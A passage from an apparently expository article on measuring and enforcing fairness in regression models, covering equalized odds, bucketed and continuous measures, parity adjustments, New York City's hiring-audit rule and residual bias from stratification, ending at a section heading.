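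The paper also tests fair dummies on Communities and Crime and on a medical survey of 15,656 people. Models without a penalty had small p-values. Fair dummies and two earlier methods produced p-values spread between 0 and 1, with slightly higher errors than the unpenalized models. Fair dummies was slightly more accurate than the other two methods.

These p-values are weak evidence of fairness. Romano and colleagues used the whole data set to choose each method's settings, partly by whether the resulting model passed this same test. Each test on the crime data also used only about 400 communities, so it could easily miss a violation. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that, for regression, there is no known way to bound precisely how far a model is from exact equalized odds.

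### Penalizing the maximal correlation

Ordinary correlation can miss severe violations of equalized odds. Among people who earn $60,000, the earlier model predicts $58,000 for every woman and either $48,000 or $68,000 for every man. The average prediction is the same for both sexes, so the correlation between prediction and sex is zero. But the prediction's distance from $58,000 is zero for every woman and $10,000 for every man, so that distance has a correlation of 1 with sex.

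The *maximal correlation* of two variables is the highest correlation that any function of one can have with any function of the other. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the variables are independent. In *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019) take the maximal correlation between prediction and attribute at each label value, and use the largest to measure violations of equalized odds. This measure also works for continuous attributes such as age.

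Searching over all functions would be impractical during training, so they penalize an upper bound based on the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ [P(ŷ, a) − P(ŷ)P(a)]² / [P(ŷ)P(a)],

where all the probabilities are conditional on the label. The bound comes from a 1975 theorem of Witsenhausen. For discrete variables, the maximal correlation equals the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries P(ŷ, a)/√(P(ŷ)P(a)). (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.) The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1, and the squares of all of them add up to 1 + χ². The square of the maximal correlation is therefore at most χ².

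With two groups, the matrix has only two singular values, so the squared maximal correlation equals χ². The penalty is still weaker than the original constraint, because it adds up χ² over all label values, while the constraint applies to the worst one. A model that treats women badly only in a narrow range of salaries can therefore have a small penalty.

The penalty requires estimating the densities of predictions and attributes at each label value. These estimates have to use data from nearby labels, so one must choose an amount of smoothing instead of a bucket width.

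On the crime data, neural networks reached a given level of fairness with less loss of accuracy than linear models. The penalty also worked with small training batches of 200 communities. But the maximal correlations that Mary and colleagues plot are roughly between 0.4 and 0.7, which is far from independence. Some of that may be noise, because the maximum of many rough estimates tends to be too high. Small data sets were also a problem. On two-class German credit data, their penalty reduced the gap in true positive rates from 47 to 25 percentage points, while an earlier method achieved a gap of 5.

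### Guessing the group from the prediction

Suppose one classifier guesses people's sex from their salary, and another guesses it from their salary and the model's prediction. If the model satisfies exact equalized odds, the prediction gives the second classifier no advantage. Steinberg and colleagues use this idea to estimate the conditional mutual information between prediction and attribute given the label:

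Î = (1/n) · Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)].

Here ρ is the probability that a classifier assigns to person i's actual group. If the first classifier assigns a woman a 40% chance of being a woman and the second assigns her 60%, she contributes log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Dividing Î by the uncertainty about sex that remains once salary is known puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also propose a *density-ratio* measure. For each person, it divides the probability density of their prediction among men with the same salary by the density among women with that salary. The average of these ratios is 1 for a fair model. Bayes' rule gives the ratios from the same two classifiers.

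In simulations of 1,000 people each, the scaled information measure was 0.89 when one group had higher predictions on average, 0.32 when only the spread of predictions differed, and −0.006 when the model was fair. (True mutual information is never negative, but estimates on held-out data can be.) The measure can therefore detect differences in spread that a comparison of averages would miss.

The two measures sometimes disagreed on real data. When Steinberg and colleagues applied the group penalty of Berk and colleagues to the crime data, the density ratio indicated a fair model at a lower λ than the information measure did. They suggest that violations against the two groups had cancelled in the average ratio. With exact probabilities, this can't happen. The average ratio at a given label is then

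1 + P(A = 1 | y) · χ²,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two groups' predictions at that label. It is never below 1, and equals 1 only if the groups' distributions match. The apparent fairness must therefore have come from errors in the classifiers or from chance.

Both measures require choosing a classifier instead of a bucket width. A classifier that is too simple will miss violations, as a very wide bucket would. Steinberg and colleagues admit that when the predictions don't improve a classifier, it is hard to tell whether the model is fair or the classifier is poor.

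In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025), Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad examined how much this choice matters. They trained 22 models on each of three data sets and scored every model with the density-ratio measure, using different classifiers. The table gives the Spearman correlation between two classifiers' scores for equalized odds. It is 1 if the classifiers rank the 22 models in the same order, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

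| Classifiers compared | Law school grades | Crime rates | Insurance costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression and lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression and Gaussian kernel | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Logistic regression and polynomial kernel | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Gaussian kernel and polynomial kernel | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.59 |

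Someone who used these scores to pick the fairest insurance model could reach nearly opposite conclusions depending on the classifier. The agreement in the first two rows is not reassuring, because ridge and lasso are logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and the penalty changes little when there are only two inputs.

Almajed and colleagues trace part of the problem to extreme probabilities. If a classifier's confidence that someone belongs to a group rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, the ratio of the two groups' probabilities rises from 999 to 9,999. In their example, which uses the statistical parity version of the measure, one model on the crime data scored 79.78, and 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 reduced the score to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94, which is close to perfect fairness.

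The study does not cover the information measure, which Steinberg and colleagues already preferred as more numerically robust. Extreme probabilities should affect that measure less, because raising a classifier's confidence in the correct group from 0.999 to 0.9999 changes the logarithm by less than 0.001. Confident mistakes still have a large effect, and the choice of classifier still matters. For example, logistic regression on salary and prediction draws a straight boundary between the groups, so it can't detect a difference in spread alone.

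### Continuous attributes and reweighting

Classifiers don't work for a continuous attribute such as age. Xi and Yu instead fit two linear regressions that predict the attribute, one from the label alone and one from the label and the prediction, and assume normally distributed errors. (Their printed formula uses the prediction in place of the label in the first regression, which would measure a different criterion.) The resulting estimate simplifies to

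Ĉ = log(σ₁/σ₂),

where σ₁ is the typical error of the regression on the label alone and σ₂ that of the regression on both. It therefore measures only how much the prediction improves a straight-line guess. If a model favours 40-year-olds over both younger and older people, Ĉ can be close to zero. The assumption of a linear relationship takes the place of the bucket width here.

Their training method, FairReweighing, gives each person the weight

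W(a, y) = p(a) · p(y) / p(a, y).

Suppose half the sample are women and 2% of people earn about $150,000, but women who earn that much make up only 0.5% of the sample. If sex and salary were independent, they would make up 1%, so each of these women gets a weight of 2. Sex and salary are independent in the weighted data.

With buckets, a developer would get these proportions by counting. Xi and Yu instead estimate densities, either by counting the people within a radius of 0.5 or by kernel density estimation with a bandwidth of 0.2. This avoids bucket boundaries but still requires tuning a width, which they did by cross-validation. The radius may be large, because they mention standardizing the data only for the kernel version. Without standardization, a radius of 0.5 on crime rates scaled from 0 to 1 would include at least half of the label range.

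The method provably achieves equalized odds on the training data if the model's other inputs are independent of the protected attribute given the label. In the salary example, women and men who earn the same would need to have the same mix of occupations, education and experience. But if that were true, any model that ignored sex would satisfy equalized odds without reweighting. The proof is therefore useful only for models that take the protected attribute as an input.

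The experimental results are better evidence. These are for a linear model with race as a two-valued attribute:

| Training | Crime: squared error | Crime: information | Law school: squared error | Law school: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.020 | 0.191 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Penalty of Berk and colleagues | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| FairReweighing, radius | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 0.014 |
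| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.079 | 0.017 |

When the attribute was the percentage of Black residents, Ĉ fell from 0.205 to 0.011 with the radius version and to 0.055 with the penalty of Berk and colleagues. In a simulation where Xi and Yu knew the true densities, weights based on those densities reduced the information measure from 0.157 to 0.008, and weights based on estimated densities reduced it almost as much, to about 0.017.

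Xi and Yu call FairReweighing the first method designed for this criterion in regression, but fair dummies and the maximal correlation penalty were designed for the same purpose years earlier. Xi and Yu don't compare FairReweighing with either one, so it is unknown whether it outperforms other methods built for equalized odds.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Xu puts accuracy and fairness on a common scale. *Utility* is the mutual information between prediction and label, I(Ŷ; Y), and *violation* is I(Ŷ; A | Y), the quantity that Steinberg and colleagues estimate. Together they make up everything the prediction reveals about the label and the attribute:

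I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; (Y, A)).

A perfect model can have high utility and no violation, so the identity doesn't force a trade-off. Xu asks how much utility is possible at each level of violation, and calls this curve the frontier. Xu proves that the frontier is concave if a developer may choose between two models at random for each person and reveal which one was used. Each equal reduction in violation then lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. On a two-class data set about bank customers, the loss of utility rose steeply as the violation approached zero.

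Xu derives a strict trade-off under two assumptions. The other inputs must be independent of the protected attribute given the label, as Xi and Yu also assume, and the groups' label ranges must overlap. The best model with no violation is then exactly as useful as the best model that ignores the protected attribute, and any extra utility requires some violation. Real data rarely meet the independence assumption exactly, so Xu treats the result as a guide to interpreting measured trade-offs.

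Xu's own training penalty requires discrete variables, which favours buckets, because a developer can then estimate the violation by counting. The estimate is too high by a known amount, roughly K(m − 1)/2n for K buckets, m possible predictions, two groups and n people. With ten label buckets, ten prediction bins and the 1,994 communities of the crime data, this bias is about 0.023. That is as large as the violation that remained after FairReweighing, but a developer can subtract it. Xu warns that methods relying on a second trained model can underestimate dependence by an unknown amount when that model is poor.

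### Comparing people in pairs

The condition in *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) requires only judgments about which of two people has the higher label, not the label values themselves. This is useful when labels come from human raters, who often find it easier to say which of two software tasks needs more work than to put a number on each.

A model satisfies *comparative separation* if the order in which it ranks two people is independent of their groups, given their true order. If the label is income, for example, the model must rank pairs correctly equally often for every combination of the higher and lower earners' genders. An auditor can test this by comparing the proportions of correctly ranked pairs, without estimating densities or training extra classifiers.

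Xi and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the condition is equivalent to equalized odds. An auditor needs about twice as many pairs as individual labels to get the same power, because half the pairs have equal labels and so can't be ordered. They apply the same definition to regression, but they don't prove that it is equivalent to equalized odds there, and it isn't.

Suppose women's salaries are spread evenly between $50,000 and $60,000, and men's between $40,000 and $140,000. A model predicts everyone's true salary plus a random error with a standard deviation of $10,000. It satisfies exact equalized odds because the errors don't depend on sex. But it ranks about 90% of pairs of men correctly and only 59% of pairs of women, because two women's salaries are usually much closer together. Ranking accuracy can also be equal when equalized odds fails. If all salaries are multiples of $100,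 the earlier model, whose predictions are $1 too low for women and $1 too high for men, ranks every pair with different salaries correctly.

The auditor's choice of pairs therefore matters as much as the bucket width did. Comparing only pairs with similar salary gaps would reduce the problem in the first example, but it requires knowing the salaries, and someone would have to decide which gaps count as similar.

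Xi and colleagues consider the existing information-based measures for regression unreliable because they depend on additional predictors. Two of these researchers developed FairReweighing, whose reported advantage is based on those measures.

### Training one model across all the buckets

Ghassemi and colleagues object to fitting a separate model in each small group. Their own method still needs several people at each level of the legitimate feature, so they assume the feature is discrete or the user has already divided it into levels. They train a single model on all the data and penalize differences between groups at each level.

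The penalty uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average amount by which one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. If the model predicts $50,000 and $60,000 for two women, and $54,000 and $66,000 for two men, the distance is $5,000. The distance compares whole distributions, so it also detects differences in spread. The penalty averages these distances over the levels, and the developer chooses whether to weight all levels equally or by how many people they contain.

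The same penalty could use salary buckets instead of income levels, because it needs the true label only during training. It would then target bucketed equalized odds directly, which most existing bucketed methods don't. Each bucket would need enough women and men to compare their predictions, but not enough to train a model. Weighting the buckets equally would give a nearly empty top bucket as much influence as any other, while weighting them by population would give the few women in that bucket little influence on the model.

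## The case for not conditioning on the label

The bucketed and continuous methods in the last two sections all compare people by their recorded label, even if past discrimination affected it. Suppose an employer pays women $6,000 less than men for the same work. A woman who earns $60,000 does the same work as a man who earns $66,000, but equalized odds compares her with men who earn $60,000.

Conditioning on the label can penalize a model for correcting bias in the labels. Suppose a developer takes a model that predicts recorded salaries perfectly and adds $6,000 to every woman's prediction to undo the underpayment. The corrected model violates exact equalized odds at every salary, and it also fails the bucketed condition. If recorded salaries are spread evenly across a bucket from $50,000 to $60,000, the men's predictions run from $50,000 to $60,000 and the women's from $56,000 to $66,000,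 so the largest gap between the two distribution functions is 0.6. But if women and men do equally valuable work overall, the corrected model satisfies statistical parity, which is the bucketed condition with a single bucket.

The worry applies to many labels besides pay. *Fair Regression* gives the example of a model that scores job applicants and learns from past hiring decisions. If interviewers favoured men, the label "hired" reflects their favouritism.

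### Adjusting predictions without labels

The definition of parity doesn't involve the label, so a developer can impose parity on a finished model using only predictions and protected attributes. This matters because an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done, and a lender may wait years to learn who repays. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* trains an ordinary model on a labeled sample, then uses a second, unlabeled sample to adjust its predictions. The bound on the remaining disparity depends on the size of the unlabeled sample and holds however poor the original model was.

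The best possible adjustment is also known. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, credit it to a 2020 paper by Chzhen and others. It is the percentile method described earlier, applied to everyone at once instead of within buckets, with each group weighted by its share of the population. If the original predictions were the best available, this raises the mean squared error by

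p_w · p_m · (average squared gap between the groups' predictions at the same percentile),

where p_w and p_m are the shares of women and men. No other model that satisfies parity has a smaller increase.

Solutions also exist for a looser requirement. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, let the groups' predictions differ by up to a chosen tolerance, and derive the best adjustment for two groups under three ways of measuring the difference. These invented figures show what each does to the gap between men's and women's predictions:

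| Percentile | Original gap | Limit on the average gap | Limit on the root-mean-square gap | Limit on the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 50th | $4,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 90th | $12,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |

The first limit subtracts the same amount (here $3,000) from every gap and stops at zero, the second shrinks every gap by the same factor, and the third caps the gaps. Bucketed equalized odds has no equally explicit adjustment, because the adjustment would depend on the unknown label.

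All of this assumes that the model is allowed to use the protected attribute. If it isn't, the best parity model in effect estimates the attribute, as Generali Lince and colleagues explain. It adjusts each prediction according to how strongly the person's other characteristics point to one group.

Parity also leaves some label bias in place. The percentile method keeps the ranking within each group, which comes from a model trained on the labels. If the employer underpaid only mothers, the adjustment would raise women's predictions as a group but leave mothers ranked too low among women.

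### Rounding the predictions

For real-valued predictions, parity requires infinitely many constraints, one for each threshold. *Fair Regression* reduces these to N constraints by rounding predictions down to a grid of N equally spaced values between 0 and 1. Rounded predictions take only these values, so one constraint per value covers all thresholds.

The next step turns regression into classification. Raising a prediction by one grid step changes the loss by a known amount, so the total loss is a starting value plus the changes for all the steps taken. Choosing a prediction therefore means answering N linked yes-or-no questions of the form "is the prediction at least z?", each with a known effect on the loss. Parity requires equal rates of "yes" for women and men at each z. An existing algorithm for fair classification can then solve the problem. It repeatedly trains a model and raises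 the penalty at thresholds where the rates still differ, then returns a random mixture of the models it trained.

The method also rounds labels, but only to calculate the loss. The fairness constraint does not use the rounded labels, so they are not label buckets.

Rounding adds at most 1/N to the average loss, provided the loss changes no faster than the prediction does. The experiments used N = 40, which gives a bound of 0.025. This bound is not very reassuring for the Communities and Crime data, where an ordinary model's entire loss on this scale (half the squared error) is only about 0.01. Rounding probably adds much less than the bound allows, since it moves each prediction by at most 1/40. The method greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy on most of the data sets, but reducing disparity on Communities and Crime meant losing more accuracy.

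The choice of grid also affects how large a disparity looks. Generali Lince and colleagues measured parity gaps with the predictions split into 20, 50 and 100 equal-width bins, and again with 50 equal-probability bins. The gaps grew with finer bins, especially in total variation distance, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same on all four data sets.

Sampling noise accounts for at least part of this growth. Suppose a model satisfies parity perfectly and an auditor samples 200 women and 200 men, whose predictions fall evenly across the bins. Chance alone then produces an average total variation distance of about 0.17 with 20 bins, 0.28 with 50 and 0.38 with 100. A reported distance of 0.3 therefore means little without the number of bins and the sample size. The largest gap between distribution functions is less sensitive, because it doesn't add up the noise from every bin.

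### A cap on each group's error

*Fair Regression* also studies a criterion called *bounded group loss*. A model satisfies it at level ζ if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y) | A = a] ≤ ζ, for every group a,

where ℓ is the loss. For example, the model's average error might have to be at most $8,000 for women and at most $8,000 for men. Unlike a requirement of equal errors, the cap gives a developer no reason to make predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

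Training needs no grid; the algorithm gives more weight to people in a group whose error exceeds the cap, retrains the model, and repeats. If women are 10% of the sample and the penalty on their average loss is 0.2, each woman counts three times as much as she would in ordinary training. If no available model can meet the cap, the algorithm reports this. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu suggest treating such a failure as a sign that the developer needs more data on the group or more informative inputs. Their experiments test only parity, so they don't show how well the cap works in practice.

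Bounded group loss doesn't condition on the label, but it still uses the label to measure error, so it offers no protection if the label is biased. Adding $6,000 to the predictions for underpaid women would count as making the model less accurate for them.

### Parity only where decisions are made

Full parity changes predictions across the whole range, including parts that affect no decision. The March 2026 paper on localized parity requires parity only at a few thresholds or quantiles. A lender with a cut-off at $60,000 could require the same share of women and men to have predictions above it, without constraining the rest of the distribution. The paper notes that pay-transparency rules in the EU and Britain already focus on medians and quartiles.

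The adjustment adds a penalty, which may be negative, to any prediction at or below a threshold, and the penalty differs by group. Each person then gets the grid value that minimizes the sum of the penalty and the squared change from the original prediction. Suppose the penalty for women at the $60,000 threshold is just large enough to justify a change of $3,000. A woman with a prediction of $58,000 moves to just above the threshold, while one with a prediction of $51,000 stays where she is. This leaves a gap in women's predictions below $60,000 and a cluster just above it.

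With a grid of G points between −A and A, rounding raises the mean squared error by at most a constant times A²/G. The experiments used 201 points between −100 and 100, for which the proof gives a bound of several hundred. Rounding can increase the error by far less than this, since neighbouring grid points are one unit apart. A finer grid also requires more unlabeled data, because the bound on the remaining disparity contains a term G²/n for n unlabeled people. The paper recommends setting G to the cube root of n, which for 201 points would mean about 8 million people, whereas each simulation had 4,000.

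In those simulations, one group's outcomes were at least 15 points higher than the other's for people with the same inputs. Matching the groups at three quartiles closed the gaps at those points and changed predictions less than matching the whole distribution did. The crime data showed the same pattern. However, the error measure was the distance from the unconstrained model's predictions, so the simulations show how far predictions moved, not how accurate they were. The paper warns that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere, and recommends publishing the thresholds and testing alternatives.

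### New York City's rule for scores

New York City already uses a one-threshold version of parity. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculation in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If the tool gives candidates a score, the auditor must:

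1. find the median score of the whole sample;
2. calculate each category's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above that median;
3. divide each scoring rate by the highest one to get the *impact ratio*.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In DCWP's example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". The scoring rate is 54.3% for the 92 men and 44.7% for the 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. The calculation uses no label, and it is hard to imagine what the true label for culture fit would be.

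Small categories are a problem here too. One category in the example has only four people, so one person changes its scoring rate by 25 percentage points. Auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, but that rule doesn't cover this category, which has 2.4% (four of 168 people).

The first draft of the rule compared average scores. *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, a critique by Holistic AI, which offers such audits, shows that adding 30 points to everyone's score could raise the ratio of averages from about 0.66 to 0.83. The median rule fixes this, since adding a constant doesn't change who is above the median. But it can still miss large disparities. If men all score around 50 while half the women score around 25 and half around 75, both groups have a scoring rate of about 50%, but an employer who hires the top 20% would hire almost only women.

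Holistic AI raised the problem in the public comments listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, but that part of the rule was unchanged when it took effect on July 5, 2023. A threshold at the employer's actual cut-off would be more informative than one at the median. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, although Holistic AI notes that people in the field commonly use four-fifths. The state comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

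### When the groups' labels differ

The main objection to parity is that a perfect predictor violates it whenever the groups' label distributions differ. In the earlier example with equal numbers of women (earning $30,000 to $70,000) and men ($50,000 to $90,000), men earn $20,000 more than women at every percentile. Under parity, even a developer who knew everyone's salary would minimize squared error by predicting $10,000 too much for every woman and $10,000 too little for every man.

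Imposing parity can make real models much less accurate. On the crime data, where the groups were communities with and without a white majority, Generali Lince and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.020 for an ordinary random forest. Parity raised the error to 0.045, or to 0.037 when the model could use the protected attribute. Predicting the same crime rate everywhere would have given 0.055. On law school grades, the error rose only from 0.008 to 0.009.

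A perfect predictor satisfies bounded group loss, but the constraint doesn't account for the direction of errors. The earlier model that is $5,000 too low for every woman and $5,000 too high for every man meets a cap of $5,000 on the average error. A model can also meet the cap while making large errors for a few people. If it is exactly right for 90 women and $30,000 too low for the other ten, who are the highest paid, the average error for women is $3,000. Comparing predictions within salary buckets would reveal both problems.

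### Is the recorded label a fair basis for comparison?

The disagreement is about whether two people with the same recorded label should count as alike. The answer depends on how the model is used as well as on the label. A lender estimating what a woman can repay needs a model that predicts her actual salary, even if her employer underpays her. An employer who used the same model to set her next salary would repeat the underpayment.

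Anyone who defends parity as a correction for biased labels must still assume that, without discrimination, the groups' labels would have had roughly the same distribution. If discrimination lowered women's salaries by $6,000 but the recorded gap is $20,000, parity corrects too much and equalized odds too little.

Predictions, recorded labels and protected attributes can't show whether a gap between groups in the recorded labels comes from bias or a real difference, however large the sample. An employer who underpays women by $6,000 and one whose female staff do work worth $6,000 less can produce identical data. *Fair Regression* treats a large loss of accuracy under parity as a reason to investigate the data, but either biased labels or real differences between groups can cause that loss.

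A second measure of the same outcome, less exposed to the suspected bias, would provide more useful evidence. For grades, an auditor could have examiners re-mark a sample of papers without seeing the students' names. For pay, the auditor could compare women and men with the same job and the same measured output. If women consistently have lower recorded labels than men with the same result on the second measure, that is evidence against conditioning on the recorded label. The second measure may also be biased.

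If an auditor can roughly estimate the bias from this evidence, they can correct the labels and condition on the corrected values instead of dropping conditioning. A small bias matters less when the buckets are wide. If women's salaries are spread evenly across $10,000 buckets, a label that is $500 too low puts 5% of women in the wrong bucket, and one that is $6,000 too low puts 60% in the wrong bucket. When the size of the bias is uncertain, the auditor can repeat the audit with women's salaries raised by $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and report whether the result changes.

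## What a bucketed result shows about exact equalized odds

Within a single bucket, bucketed equalized odds is statistical parity, so both standard objections to parity also apply there. A model that satisfies exact equalized odds can fail in a bucket, even if its predictions are perfect. A model can also pass in every bucket and still violate exact equalized odds.

### A perfect model that fails

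Suppose salaries run from $0 to $100,000, and we rescale them to labels y between 0 and 1. Women's salaries are spread evenly, so their density is 1. Men's salaries have density 2y, so men are twice as common around $80,000 as around $40,000. The model predicts every salary exactly, so it satisfies exact equalized odds.

With one bucket, the average prediction is 1/2 for women and ∫ y · 2y dy = 2/3 for men. The gap is 1/6, or about $16,667.

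Now cut the range into m equal buckets of width h = 1/m, and take the bucket with midpoint c.

1. The women's average in this bucket is c.
2. The men's density is proportional to y, so their average is ∫ y² dy / ∫ y dy = (c²h + h³/12) / (ch) = c + h²/(12c).
3. The gap is therefore h²/(12c).
4. A share 2ch of all men are in this bucket, so it contributes 2ch · h²/(12c) = h³/6 to the average gap over men.

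Each of the m buckets contributes the same amount, so the average gap is m · h³/6 = 1/(6m²). With ten buckets, the average gap is 1/600, or $167.

The condition covers the whole distribution of predictions, not just the average. A similar calculation shows that the largest gap between the distribution functions is 1/(4(2k − 1)) in the k-th bucket from the bottom.

| Buckets | Gap in average prediction, averaged over men | Gap in distribution functions, averaged over men | Gap in distribution functions, lowest bucket |
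|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16,667 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | $4,167 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $667 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | $167 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

The last column never improves, because the lowest bucket is always a scaled-down copy of the whole range. The tolerance has to hold in every bucket, so this perfect model fails any tolerance below 0.25, regardless of the number of buckets. This is specific to the example, where the men's density falls to zero at the bottom. Where both densities change gradually and stay well above zero, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the bucket width.

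If the buckets stay fixed, sampling more people makes a test more likely to reject the perfect model. With 7,300 women and 7,300 men in ten buckets, a test at the 5% level based on the $167 gap would reject it about nine times in ten.

### Why the failure happens

If a model satisfies exact equalized odds, women and men with the same salary y have the same chance of a prediction of at most t. Call that chance G(t | y). The gap between the groups in bucket k is then

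F_{w,k}(t) − F_{m,k}(t) = ∫ G(t | y) · [f_{w,k}(y) − f_{m,k}(y)] dy,

where f_{w,k} and f_{m,k} are the densities of women's and men's salaries within the bucket. The gap is zero if the two densities match. It is also zero if G doesn't change with salary inside the bucket. A fair model can fail only when women and men sit at different places in the bucket and the predictions respond to those places, which is what we would expect of most useful models and most pay data.

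In *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) consider three jointly normal variables, each dependent on the others, where two are independent given the third. They prove that replacing the third variable with a finite number of buckets always breaks this conditional independence. If prediction, salary and age were jointly normal in this way, a model that satisfied equalized odds for age at every exact salary would violate it on salary buckets, even with a thousand of them.

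This point is easy to miss. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, believe that Györfi and Walk missed it in a published proof, which treats a measure of dependence within cells as zero whenever conditional independence holds. They point out that averaging over the conditioning variable need not preserve independence.

### Bias left after stratification

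Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. Someone comparing the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers has to allow for their different ages, for example by comparing them within age bands. *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score* (Rubin and Rosenbaum, 2012) describes such a comparison from a 1968 paper by William Cochran. If the smokers in a band are older on average than the nonsmokers, however, some of the effect of age remains.

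Myers and Louis, in *Regression Adjustment and Stratification by Propensity Score in Treatment Effect Estimation*, give a formula for the bias left in each band, or stratum. It is the integral above, with the expected outcome in place of G. They report Cochran's result that five strata with equal numbers of people remove about 90% of the initial bias, provided the outcome depends linearly on the stratified variable. Akers (2010), in *Determination of the Optimal Number of Strata for Bias Reduction*, also quotes a figure of 95% from a 1965 article.

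Both figures are plausible, for different distributions. If the relation is linear and the groups differ only slightly, the share of bias that remains equals the share of the variable's variance within the strata. For a normal variable cut at its quintiles, this share is 10.3%, which agrees with Cochran's 90% reduction. For a uniformly distributed variable cut into m equal strata, it is 1/m², or 4% with five strata. The salary gap also falls to 4% of its original size, from $16,667 to $667.

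Splitting a normally distributed label into ten quantile buckets would leave about 4% of the bias. More than four fifths of that would come from the top and bottom buckets, which are much wider than the rest. Salaries have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, so the top bucket probably matters even more for them.

These percentages give an auditor only limited reassurance. Cochran's figure is for an average over strata, but bucketed equalized odds must hold in each bucket and for the whole distribution of predictions. The leftover bias also doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Akers simulated samples of 100 to 50,000 people with 3 to 20 strata and found that using more than five strata removed more bias, especially in large samples.

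In the simulations of Myers and Louis, the outermost strata often contained only one group when the groups differed strongly. They had to drop those strata, as an auditor would have to drop a top salary bucket with no women in it. A smooth regression curve generally had a lower overall error than any number of strata they tried. This gives some support to keeping the label continuous when the exact condition is the goal, although they were estimating one average effect, not comparing whole distributions.

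### Rounding the predictions too

An auditor could put the predictions into the same buckets as the labels and compare only the bucket numbers, which is classical equalized odds with K classes. A perfect model then passes, because everyone whose salary is in bucket k has a prediction in bucket k, regardless of group.

The fix works for perfect models but not for merely good ones. If the model in the salary example instead misses by a random amount, spread evenly between $10,000 too low and $10,000 too high for both sexes, exact equalized odds still holds. But if salaries and predictions are both split at $50,000, the false positive rate is 5.0% for women and 9.3% for men. The rates differ because, among people who earn less than $50,000, the model can wrongly place only those who earn more than $40,000 above the split, and they make up 20% of the women in that group but 36% of the men.

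Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, describe the general version, in which all three variables arrive in bands. They conclude that independence between the continuous variables doesn't carry over to the banded ones, assuming that no dependence cancels out by coincidence. (The perfect model is an exception of the kind this assumption sets aside.)

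Rounding the predictions also hides differences within a bucket. A model would pass even if it predicted $50,001 for every woman in the $50,000 to $60,000 bucket and $59,999 for every man in it. The hit rate of Oneto and colleagues hides more, because it doesn't record which wrong bucket a prediction falls in.

*A Bayesian Multiresolution Independence Test for Continuous Variables* (Margaritis and Thrun, 2013) explains why coarser predictions can only make a model look fairer. If two variables are independent on a fine grid, they stay independent when we merge neighbouring cells, but the reverse doesn't hold. The paper plots two data sets, one strongly dependent and one independent by construction, whose counts on a 3 × 4 grid look almost the same. This rule doesn't extend to the label's buckets, where a larger K isn't always stricter.

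So rounding the predictions lets the perfect model pass but hides real disparities. Using a finer grid for the predictions than for the labels would reveal more of these disparities, but the perfect model would fail again.

### When the data contain only bands

Some surveys record income only in bands, so an auditor can't narrow the buckets. Both papers by Sun and colleagues give a test of the exact condition that works anyway, if the auditor assumes that the underlying variables are jointly normal, possibly after stretching or squeezing each variable's scale.

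The 2024 method cuts each banded variable in two at its mean and, for each pair of variables, finds the share of people above both cuts. Under normality, this share determines the correlation between the underlying variables. If both cuts fall at the median, a quarter of people are above both when the correlation is zero, and a third are when it is 0.5. The auditor then uses standard formulas to calculate, from these pairwise correlations, the correlation between prediction and attribute with the label held fixed, and tests whether it is zero.

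Splitting each variable in two wastes information. Ten bands per variable give 100 cells, each of which supplies an equation for the same correlation. The method in the 2025 paper uses all 100 equations at once, so its estimate varies less and it needs fewer people.

The normality assumption rules out salaries with hidden codes, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. But it is a strong assumption because it reduces the relation between two variables to a single number. These tests would therefore miss a model whose predictions for women and men differ only in spread. The assumption also suits some attributes better than others. Age bands come from an underlying number, but it's hard to say what normally distributed quantity would lie behind a person's recorded sex.

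### An unfair model that passes

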